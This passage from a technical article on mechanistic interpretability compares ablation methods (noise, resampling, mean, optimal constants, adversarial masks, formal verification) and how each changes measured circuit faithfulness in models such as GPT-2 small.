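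The effect of restoring a component also depends on its depth. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination and raises the score of "Prize". Damaging either one breaks the behaviour. If the corrupted prompt is random words, restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, because the model computed the neuron's saved value when everything before it was intact. The neuron is sufficient only in that sense, since it could not complete the phrase by itself.

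Chen and colleagues looked for both kinds of gate in GPT-2 small. They treated a connection as part of an AND gate if it appeared only in the damaging tests, and as part of an OR gate if it appeared only in the restoring tests. On the name-completion task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as backups for one another, while the AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

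Most automated methods for finding circuits only damage clean runs. When Chen and colleagues added restoring to three of them, the resulting circuits were more complete. Removing such a circuit hurt performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by damaging alone. But the new circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour any better, because one of two interchangeable paths is enough to reproduce it.

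Restoring can also overstate a component's importance when the replacement merely breaks the model. Researchers often measure performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. Suppose this is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A replacement that disrupts the model so that it scores both answers equally moves the difference from −3 to 0, which counts as restoring half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the score of each answer separately.

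### Gaussian noise and replaced words

A researcher can also corrupt a run without a second prompt, by adding noise to the embeddings of the important words. Meng and colleagues introduced this method in 2022 to find where language models recall facts, and used the results to choose where to edit the models. They added Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) to the embedding of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then restored parts of the model to see which ones brought back the right answer.

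Zhang and Nanda tested whether the results depended on the noise. They collected 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL. They corrupted each subject either by adding noise with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, or by replacing it with a similar subject of the same length in tokens, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. In both cases they restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time.

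With noise, the effect of restoring layers peaked clearly around layer 16, which fits the claim that middle layers recall facts. This peak did not stand out when subjects were replaced instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

In the noise experiments, restoring several layers together also gave a higher peak than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. The peak was 1.40 times as high for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. So even the result with noise is better evidence for a group of layers than for any single one.

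The two methods also found different heads on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda altered the repeated name, restored one head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the right name, replacement detected three of the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Noise also detected a head that recognises repeated tokens, but replacement did not. Earlier researchers had placed all the detected heads in the circuit, but neither method came close to finding the whole circuit.

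Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model off-distribution. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average. With a replaced name, they kept the same pattern but attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention, giving 26% to one name and 21% to the other. This split alone is weak evidence of a malfunction, since a model working normally might also divide its attention if it couldn't identify the repeated name.

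A second test is more persuasive. The four steering heads provide most of the signal that guides the name movers, so restoring those heads should repair the prediction. Restoring them recovered 104% of the logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs when the corruption was replacement, but only 49% when it was noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also sends other corrupted information to the name movers. They call their evidence tentative and don't claim that the earlier results from noise were illusory. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, replacement gave the sharper peak. They tested only restoring components in a corrupted run, so their results don't show how the two kinds of corruption compare when a researcher damages a clean run.

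Noise did have an advantage in detecting two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the probability of the right name. Restoring these heads should lower it further, but with a replaced name the probability was already down to 0.03 on average and had little room to fall. Zhang and Nanda detected only one of the heads that way, but both with noise, where the probability was 0.13. They detected both with replacement too when they measured the logit difference, because it has no lower limit.

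Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers rarely used noise by 2024. One reason is that its effect depends heavily on how much is added. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model could sometimes still give the right answer, so there was no lost performance to restore.

### Causal scrubbing

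Most of the experiments so far replace one component or a small group. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test a complete explanation of a behaviour. The method resamples everything the explanation treats as irrelevant, all in a single run.

The researcher has to state what each important component computes. In Redwood Research's example, a model reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and a later component checks whether either test succeeded. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so if the hypothesis is right, A's output on one input should work just as well on the other.

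The algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards. For each important component, it picks a random input on which the hypothesis assigns that component the same value as on the original input. For the other components, it picks any input. It makes all these swaps together, so one run can combine many inputs. If the hypothesis is accurate, the loss should hardly change.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The basic hypothesis was that three particular heads pass information to the output. The score was 88% after adding an account of what two of those heads read, 84% after adding an account of what the third reads instead, and 72% after adding both. The most detailed version combined up to 51 inputs in one run.

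In a two-layer model, a simple account of induction heads scored only 35% on text chosen so that induction was likely to help. A revised account, which let the heads match three tokens in a row instead of one and let information flow along several more paths, scored 86%. Resampling thus showed that these heads do something more complicated than the textbook description.

These scores are recovered fractions, so they also depend on a null model. In the parentheses experiment, Redwood Research set 0% at the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. This null model is confident, but its answers are unrelated to the inputs, so its loss is much higher than that of uninformed guessing. Suppose half of the sequences are balanced, and a classifier always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9997. Its loss is 0.0003, the same as that of Redwood Research's model. After shuffling,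 it is wrong half the time, with a loss of 8.1 nats per error, so the null loss is about 4.1. A classifier that always gives both answers a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and would score 83%.

The real data may be less regular, but the calculation shows why a score of 72% or 88% doesn't mean that a hypothesis explains that share of the behaviour. The scores are more useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model on the same data. Even then, a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, so it can score lower than a vague one even when the added detail is useful.

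A high causal scrubbing score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is true. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests on artificial networks whose computations the researchers knew. The method confirmed correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong some others were, but certain false hypotheses recovered the full loss. In those cases, the swaps improved the predictions on some inputs and worsened them on others, and the changes cancelled out in the average. Comparing the losses input by input would help expose such cases.

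One of the post's authors later commented that causal scrubbing's main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which helped persuade the group to stop working on it. The author suggested that others had rarely adopted the method because it is awkward to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it with some success on very small models, and that an explanation of how one such model does modular arithmetic had held up well.

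## Choosing the replacement that does the least or the most damage

Researchers usually replace a part's value with zero, a mean or its value on another input before they know how much damage this will do. They can also choose a replacement by how much damage it does. Optimal ablation uses the constant that damages the model's output least. Some recent methods look for the most damaging replacement instead, and treat a part as unimportant only if no way of removing it does harm.

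### The case for the least harmful constant

Li and Janson base optimal ablation on the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without a given component. They measure performance by closeness to the full model's own predictions. The researcher changes only the component's value, because retraining would produce a different model. The replacement value must carry no information about the current input, so it has to be a constant or a random value drawn independently of the input. Li and Janson measure the component's importance using whichever of these replacements does the least damage.

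The argument depends mostly on using the best replacement, meaning the one that does the least damage. Suppose two replacements both remove everything a component conveys about the input, but one raises the loss by 1 nat and the other by 3. Missing information can't explain the extra 2 nats, because the model lacked the same information both times. The worse replacement must have given the later layers misleading information. Li and Janson call this kind of harm spoofing, and they call the harm from missing information deletion.

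They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. The full classifier is always certain of the right label. If it lost the component's information, it should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite, though only 0.69 nats of it comes from deleting the component's information.

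Spoofing and going off-distribution are different. The classifier in this example regularly uses the inserted value, yet the value still misleads. Li and Janson point out that almost any change to one neuron takes a network off-distribution, because the other neurons in its layer nearly determine its value, but not every such change misleads the later layers.

### The definition and the proof

Let g(a) be the average damage over the task's inputs when a component always outputs the constant a:

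g(a) = average of L(model with the component set to a, full model)

Here L is the measure of distance between the two outputs, such as KL divergence. The optimal constant a* minimizes g(a), and the component's effect size is g(a*).

By definition, no other constant can do less damage than a*. Li and Janson prove that no random replacement can either, as long as it is independent of the input. Because of that independence, the runs that draw a given value a still have a typical sample of the task's inputs, so their average damage is g(a). The overall damage is the average of g(a) over the values drawn, and since each g(a) is at least g(a*), the average is too.

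The component that outputs 2 on half of all inputs and 4 on the rest is an example. If damage is measured as squared error, always inserting 2 does an average damage of 2, and so does always inserting 4. Resampling mixes these two constants, so its average damage is also 2. Always inserting 3 does an average damage of 1.

The proof covers zero, mean and resample ablation, but not counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the original sentence. It also assumes that the researcher has found the true minimum.

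### Results in GPT-2 small

There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start from the component's mean and repeatedly adjust the constant, but not the model's weights, to reduce the damage on a small batch of prompts.

They tested all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, with a separate constant for each position in the prompt. They left the first position alone because it holds the same padding token in every prompt. For heads, they fitted the constant before the output projection, so that it could write to the residual stream only what the head itself could write.

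| Replacement | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average effect (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

By Li and Janson's definition, any part of a component's measured effect above the optimal effect is spoofing. For the median component, spoofing accounts for two thirds of the effect under mean ablation and 82% under resampling.

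Counterfactual ablation is a useful check on the rankings because its replacement values come from a matched prompt and so conflict little with the original one. The rankings from optimal ablation correlate highly with those from counterfactual ablation, which is encouraging, but counterfactual ablation measures only what a component conveys about the names.

The two methods also disagree more than the correlation suggests. For the median component, the optimal effect is 89% of the counterfactual effect, but the average optimal effect is only 12% of the average counterfactual effect. These figures are compatible only if the gap is concentrated in the components that matter most under counterfactual ablation. The half of the components with the highest ratios of optimal to counterfactual effect can account for at most about 13% of the total counterfactual damage. Spoofing may explain the gap,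 since a name from another prompt pushes the model towards a wrong answer. But a fitted constant might also help the rest of the network make up for the missing component.

Li and Janson also used fitted constants to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They replaced the subject's embeddings with a constant, whereas Meng and colleagues added noise to them. They then restored the attention outputs at the last token, five layers at a time. The recovered share of the lost probability peaked at 42.6% for layers 30 to 34, compared with 20.2% under noise. Around layers 15 to 23, it averaged 1.7%, compared with 7.0% under noise.

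The constant thus points to fewer layers. However, Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each group of layers, choosing the one that let the restored layers recover as much as possible. That fitting may explain some of the higher peak, but it less easily explains the lower values in the middle layers, because it favoured those layers too.

### Why the optimal constant is not always the mean

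In the earlier calculation for a single component, the mean was the constant replacement that did the least damage. That result depends on the network being linear and on measuring damage by squared distance, so it need not hold for a transformer, which is nonlinear, when damage is measured by KL divergence.

A threshold is enough to break the rule. Suppose a component outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest, so its mean is 1. A later unit outputs 1 if the value is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise:

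| Replacement | Later unit's output | Inputs on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (1) | Always 1 | 90% |
| Resample | 1 on a random 10% of inputs | 18% |
| Zero | Always 0 | 10% |
| Optimal (any value up to 0.5) | Always 0 | 10% |

The mean is the worst of these replacements, because the later unit responds to 1 the same way as to 10. Zero is optimal here only because the component usually outputs zero. In the earlier example of a neuron that needed a constant 3 from another component, the mean did no damage and zero destroyed the signal. Fitting the constant avoids guessing which case applies.

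### What a fitted constant can hide

A constant that is the same for every input can still encode a lot about the task. Suppose a component detects whether a review is positive, and a model that is always right relies on it completely. If half the reviews are positive, replacing the component's output with the best constant makes the model give each answer a probability of one half, which raises the average loss by 0.69 nats. If 90% are positive, the best constant can make the model answer "positive" with a probability of 0.9, and the loss rises by only 0.33 nats. If all of them are positive, the right constant adds no loss, so the component's measured importance is zero even though it does the same work as in the other cases.

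Mean ablation has a similar weakness, since a signal present in every prompt survives in the average. The weakness can be greater with a fitted constant, because the constant can be a value that the component never produces. An optimal effect near zero therefore supports only the conclusion that the component's *variation* across these inputs makes little difference to the output. Testing whether the component matters more widely requires fitting the constant on more varied inputs.

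The choice of constant also depends on which quantity the researcher minimises. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean as Li and Janson do, but minimises the cross-entropy loss on the task's data instead of the distance from the full model. Suppose the full model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, and a constant changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The cross-entropy loss falls by 0.29 nats, so removing the component looks like an improvement, but the KL divergence from the full model rises from 0 to 0.10 nats. A search that minimises cross-entropy would therefore favour this constant, while one that minimises KL divergence would move away from it.

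Li and Janson acknowledge that fitted constants may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely in complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. But *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022), which introduced the name-completion task, found heads in GPT-2 small that take over when others are removed, so spare mechanisms are a real possibility. Optimal ablation can also err by overstating a component's importance. If a component always conveys strong and exact information, every possible constant may mislead the later layers, so that even the smallest effect includes some spoofing.

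The proof shows which replacement does the least damage, but not that "importance" should mean the least damage. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to single out one correct measure. Their measure suits a researcher who wants to know how much a model needs the information in a component. Finding one harmless replacement isn't enough to discard a component as irrelevant, because other replacements may still change the output.

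### Removing any amount, in any combination

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses a stricter rule. It counts a part of a network as unimportant on an input only if one can remove any amount of it, alone or together with other unimportant parts, without changing the output.

Their parts are pieces of the network's weights. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. A trained function assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

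mask = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0, which removes the subcomponent, to 1. If g is 0.25 and r is 0.4, the mask is 0.55.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance function together. One penalty keeps the masked network's output close to the original network's, and another pushes the importances towards zero. Without the second penalty, the function could assign high importance to every subcomponent and never remove any. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small artificial networks whose mechanisms they knew, and it recovered those mechanisms.

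The stricter rule requires that any combination of components can be removed so that it doesn't discard components that cancel each other. In the earlier example, where one component adds 5 and another subtracts 5, a search for the largest removable set would discard both, since removing them together leaves the sum unchanged. The stricter rule keeps them because removing only one, or half of one, changes the sum.

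Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, give a more extreme example, in which someone invents a separate part for every input in a data set, each built to give the right output on that input alone. If the researcher always removes all the other parts together, this lookup table reproduces the network's outputs perfectly without describing how the network works. It fails if some of the supposedly irrelevant parts stay in place, because they interfere with the output.

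According to Bushnaq and colleagues, working on weights avoids the need to choose a baseline for activations. It does avoid choosing a single value, but the masks still scale each subcomponent's contribution from zero to its normal size. A constant that later layers depend on would therefore count as important, as it does under zero ablation, but not under optimal ablation, where the fitted constant could replace it.

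### From random to worst-case removal

Random masking rarely produces the most harmful combination. Suppose 100 unimportant parts each contribute a little noise to an output. Fifty add 0.1 and 50 subtract 0.1, so the noise cancels. Masking the parts at random typically shifts the output by about 0.3, while an adversary that removes only the negative parts shifts it by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues found the same problem in practice. When they trained a decomposition with random masks only, an adversary could find masks that made the model do worse than random guessing, so they added adversarial masks to the training. The adversary repeatedly adjusts the values of r, keeping each between 0 and 1, to increase the KL divergence from the original model.

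They applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, it marked 205 of about 10,000 active subcomponents as important at each position in the text. Random masks raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, and removing every subcomponent with zero importance raised it to 2.94. The loss of 2.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the original model reached it after about 12% of its training.

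The result under attack depended on how long the adversary searched:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The last two values are far higher, so the masks did more than remove information. They made the model confidently wrong, which is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

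Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every attack. In the example with 100 noisy parts, the adversary exploits noise that never matters in normal use, and one would still want to call those parts unimportant. To limit such attacks, they make the adversary use the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that it can't tune them to the noise in one text. They have no settled answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone would actually make. For example, someone who edits a model to erase its knowledge of biology needs it to keep working on other subjects, but is unlikely to choose a mask that happens to exploit the noise in some unrelated text.

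In a post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers report that adversarial masks seemed important for identifying which parts the model needed on particular prompts. They say this casts some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which often use random replacements or look for the largest set of parts they can remove without changing the output. Li and Janson's search for small circuits is close to the second approach, since it fits the constants to keep the damage low. The doubt is reasonable, but it comes from experience with weight decompositions of a small model, and the problem may be larger or smaller for attention heads and MLP blocks.

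### Using both limits

The reasoning in Li and Janson's proof also gives an upper bound on damage. The damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants, so it can't exceed the damage from the most harmful constant in the permitted range. The damage from any input-independent replacement in that range therefore lies between that of the least harmful constant and that of the most harmful one.

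The two components from the first section show how this helps. Suppose the component with mean 3 and variance 1 may take any constant value from 0 to 4, and the component with mean 0 and variance 4 may take any value from −2 to 2:

| Component | Least damage | Most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean 0, variance 4 | 4 | 8 |

Removing the second component causes damage of at least 4 under every permitted replacement. Whether the first component matters more than the second depends on the choice of replacement, because their ranges of damage overlap. If the most harmful replacement for a component had caused damage of only 0.1, a researcher could call the component unimportant without defending any particular null model.

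The upper limit needs a stated range of replacement values, because otherwise a researcher could insert ever larger numbers and make almost any component look essential. Even ordinary replacements can leave a wide gap between the limits. In Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small, the average effect was 0.0035 with fitted constants and 0.0584 with zeros, so if the range includes zero, the average upper limit is at least about 17 times the average lower limit. The effect of counterfactual ablation can fall outside these limits because its replacement still carries information about the input.

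Searches tend to make the range look too narrow. Gradient descent may stop before it reaches the best constant, so the true minimum can be lower than the reported one. An adversarial search may also miss the worst replacement, as shown by the jump from 0.83 to 40.22 with more steps.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the second problem with a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a whole range of values. They look for circuits whose output stays within a set distance of the full model's when the excluded parts take any values the network can produce on some input in a chosen region. Limiting the values this way makes the test more realistic than an unrestricted attack.

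They compared these circuits with ones found by ordinary zero or mean ablation in small image-recognition networks. Across four data sets, only 33% to 63% of the ordinary circuits passed the worst-case test. All the certified circuits passed, as the search required, and they were about the same size as the ordinary ones. Certified circuits took much longer to find. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the search took about 90 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for an ordinary circuit. Current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

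## How the reference changes the score of a whole circuit

The ablations in the earlier sections mostly replaced one component or a small group. To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its components instead, replace everything else, and check whether the model can still do the task. The null model then supplies the values for most of the network, so disturbances that hardly matter when one head is replaced can add up.

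Suppose a model's raw score for the right answer is 3 points higher than for the wrong one, and 118 of its heads lie outside the circuit. Each of these heads normally moves this gap up or down by about 0.1, depending on the prompt and independently of the others. Mean ablation removes this variation. Resampling each head separately replaces it with unrelated variation, which typically shifts the gap by about 1.1 in total. These shifts would cancel in an average over many prompts if the network were linear, but in a transformer they also change where later heads attend, so they may not cancel.

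### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses for the name-completion task called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues found it by hand, and it contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, describe the groups of heads and the positions where they work. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already occurred. The induction heads depend on previous-token heads, which work one token after the first "John" and record which token came before. At the end of the sentence, name movers copy a name into the prediction, and S-inhibition heads use the detected repetition to steer them from "John" to "Mary". The circuit also includes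 negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to, and backups for the main name movers.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues kept each of the 26 heads at its own position and replaced all other head outputs with averages. They left the MLP blocks working. They computed the averages on sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", using about seven sentences per template. No name occurs twice in these sentences, so the averages preserve the sentence's layout but not which name repeats. The circuit's score, its average logit difference between the two names divided by the full model's, was 87%.

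### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, divide such a test into six choices:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single connection or a longer path
- which replacement value to use
- whether to treat token positions separately
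- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. The table shows four of them:

| Subject of the study | Part replaced | Value | Positions | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Whole outputs | Another input | All | Restore |
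| Factual recall | Whole outputs | Another input | Specific | Restore |
| Name completion | Whole outputs | Mean | Specific | Damage |
| Automated discovery | Connections | Another input | All | Damage |
| Python documentation | Whole outputs | Another input | All | Restore |
| Comparing years | Paths | Another input | All | Damage |
| Sports facts | Paths | Another input | Specific | Damage |

Replacing individual connections is a stricter test than replacing whole outputs. Each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so a researcher can replace one head's output in the input to a single later head and leave it unchanged for the others. If the test replaces only whole outputs, any head in the circuit can still affect any later one, even if the circuit's description includes no connection between them.

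Miller and colleagues kept the name-completion circuit fixed and varied the test:

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections instead of whole outputs | Much higher |
| Resample instead of using the mean | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
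| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong name than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name higher. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that such results would have lowered the original researchers' confidence and might have led them to a different circuit.

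Mean ablation and resampling differed statistically significantly for whole outputs but not for connections. The size of the averaging set probably matters because an average over a few sentences still contains traces of particular names, which can push the model towards a wrong answer.

The order of averaging matters because a ratio of averages is different from an average of ratios. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on both. Both average 3 across the prompts, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 300% and 60%, which average to 180%.

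### A circuit that scores zero

The contrast is most extreme in the study of sports facts. The researchers prompt Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, to name the sport a famous athlete plays, and count how often it ranks the right one highest among football, baseball and basketball. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's accuracy was far higher with mean ablation than with resampling, where it fell to 0%.

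Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so 0% can't result from missing information alone. In the resampling test, the second prompt always named an athlete from a different sport. If the original prompt was about the footballer Phil Simms, the replacement values could come from a prompt about the baseball player Babe Ruth. The excluded parts of the model then supplied evidence for the wrong sport, which outweighed any evidence for the right one every time. When Miller and colleagues ablated the whole model, its accuracy was also about a third with mean values and 0% with resampled values.

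The result shows that enough information about the athlete travels outside the circuit to override what the circuit computes. This doesn't refute the original study, which was meant to locate where the model recalls the sport rather than to find a complete circuit.

### Newer tests of the same circuit

Zhang and colleagues tested the name-completion circuit again, together with three circuits found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time if their removal changes the output little. EAP-IG estimates the effect of each connection from the slope of the output. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. In their scores, 0 is the result with the whole circuit ablated in the same way, and 1 is the full model's result:

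| Circuit | Size | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

The replacement changes which circuit looks best. Edge Pruning's circuit scores furthest from 1 under mean ablation but closest under resampling. The circuit found by hand is second closest under mean ablation and furthest under resampling. This is partly because, for EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that scored at least 0.85 under resampling on a separate set of prompts, which favours these circuits in the resampling column.

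Larger models show the same sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluates circuits by replacing the excluded connections with values from a corrupted prompt. When it used mean ablation instead on a Python documentation task, one circuit in Gemma-3-1B and another in Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still had 0.92. Circuits that stayed accurate under a different replacement generally kept most of the network. This suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when a larger share of the connections is replaced, though the paper presents it as a tendency and not as a tested rule.

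Some results depend less on the choice of replacement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small by how likely they are to be backups on the name-completion task. The ranking's score for separating backups from other heads, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 whether the replacement was zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time gave lower scores that varied more with the replacement, from 0.603 to 0.753.

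### What an average score hides

A circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on most prompts. When Miller and colleagues tested the name-completion circuit, a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent. Scores get this high when the full model's logit difference between the two names is close to zero. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. These outliers are therefore weak evidence about the circuit, but scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

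Zhang and colleagues compared the circuit found by hand with GPT-2 small on prompts that the model gets wrong. When it only has to choose between the two names, the model picks the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, the circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong, choosing the correct name on the rest.

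With resampling, agreement on errors rose to 40.6% and agreement on right answers fell to 91.2%. There are only two names to choose from, so a coin toss would reproduce half of the errors, and a noisier circuit moves towards 50% agreement. The rise therefore doesn't show that resampling reveals a better explanation of the errors.

The missing errors came largely from heads that the test had replaced. Zhang and colleagues searched for excluded heads that would restore these errors, and added 63 head-position pairs to the circuit. On new prompts with mean ablation, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. With resampling, agreement improved on both errors and right answers, which is better evidence that the added heads carry real information.

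Some of this information concerned the object in the sentence. In "gave a bone to", for example, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from "bone" with what they would have read from "snack". These replacements restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors the larger circuit had newly reproduced. GPT-2 small's choice of name therefore depends partly on an irrelevant word. The original test removed that influence, and the circuit's high average score did not reveal it.

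### A compiled model with a known circuit

In a trained model, nobody knows the true circuit independently of such tests. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied tiny transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that translates a short program into weights, so the program shows what each part does.

One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, the right outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. An MLP block marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to the current position. The head also has a direct connection from the input, but it uses only the position of each token from this connection.

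Whether this connection belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the head no longer works correctly, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling replaces the connection's value with the one from another string, such as z, w, w, y, x. The letters are different, but the third token is still third, so the head receives the same positions. The output therefore doesn't change, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

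This difference affected an earlier comparison of methods. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* used two compiled models to test ACDC and two other discovery methods. It took the connections needed under zero ablation as the true circuit, but all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it. The methods failed to recover the full circuit, partly because they correctly left out connections that carried only positions. When Miller and colleagues took the connections needed under resampling as the true circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly in both models.

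At the same time, Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score connections instead of whole components. The perfect results for these two methods therefore don't come from the matching reference alone. ACDC already worked with connections, so it gives the cleanest comparison.

Perfect recovery in a compiled model is also weak evidence that the methods work well in a trained one, where information is less neatly separated. But the example shows that a discovery method can look faulty because its reference differs from the one used for the answer key. The same problem can occur when researchers grade a method by how closely it reproduces a circuit that others found by hand.

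### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine the best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if they want the name-completion circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small produce a name at all, and mean ablation if they only want to know how the model picks the right name. Miller and colleagues also recommend testing a circuit as researchers describe it, so a test should specify connections or positions if the description does. For most other choices, they see no clearly correct answer.

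One reply is that a precise question settles which ablation to use. To learn how to build a behaviour from nothing, one should use zeros. To learn how the circuit performs when the rest of the model is in a typical state, one should average the results over many resampled inputs. Mean ablation takes less compute but at best approximates this average. To learn whether the circuit still works whatever the rest of the model does, one should use the most harmful replacement.

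The reply also improves on the example of the names. Averaging over ordinary text would largely remove the signal that a name comes next, while averaging over similar sentences would not. "Mean ablation" therefore doesn't specify a task until the researcher states which texts to average over.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Both treat the ablation as part of the question, and both imply that a score means little unless the ablation is specified. They would conflict only if a fully stated question still left the choice of ablation open.

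The compiled model is the easier case, because the two ablations remove different information and a researcher only has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. Comparing mean ablation with resampling on the same set of sentences is harder. Both remove the information about which name repeats, so they set the circuit the same task, but the circuit found by hand scored 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resampling. The gap must come from something else, most likely the conflicting information that resampling adds, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A researcher still has to decide whether a good circuit should withstand such conflicts, and asking how the model picks the name doesn't settle that.

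Some of the other choices concern good measurement rather than the task, and some options are better than others. A larger averaging set gives a less noisy estimate of the same mean. Dividing one average by another avoids the huge percentages that arise when the full model has almost no preference, though it hides the spread. The ablation defines the task in the sense that it determines which information survives, but that doesn't justify every difference between scores.

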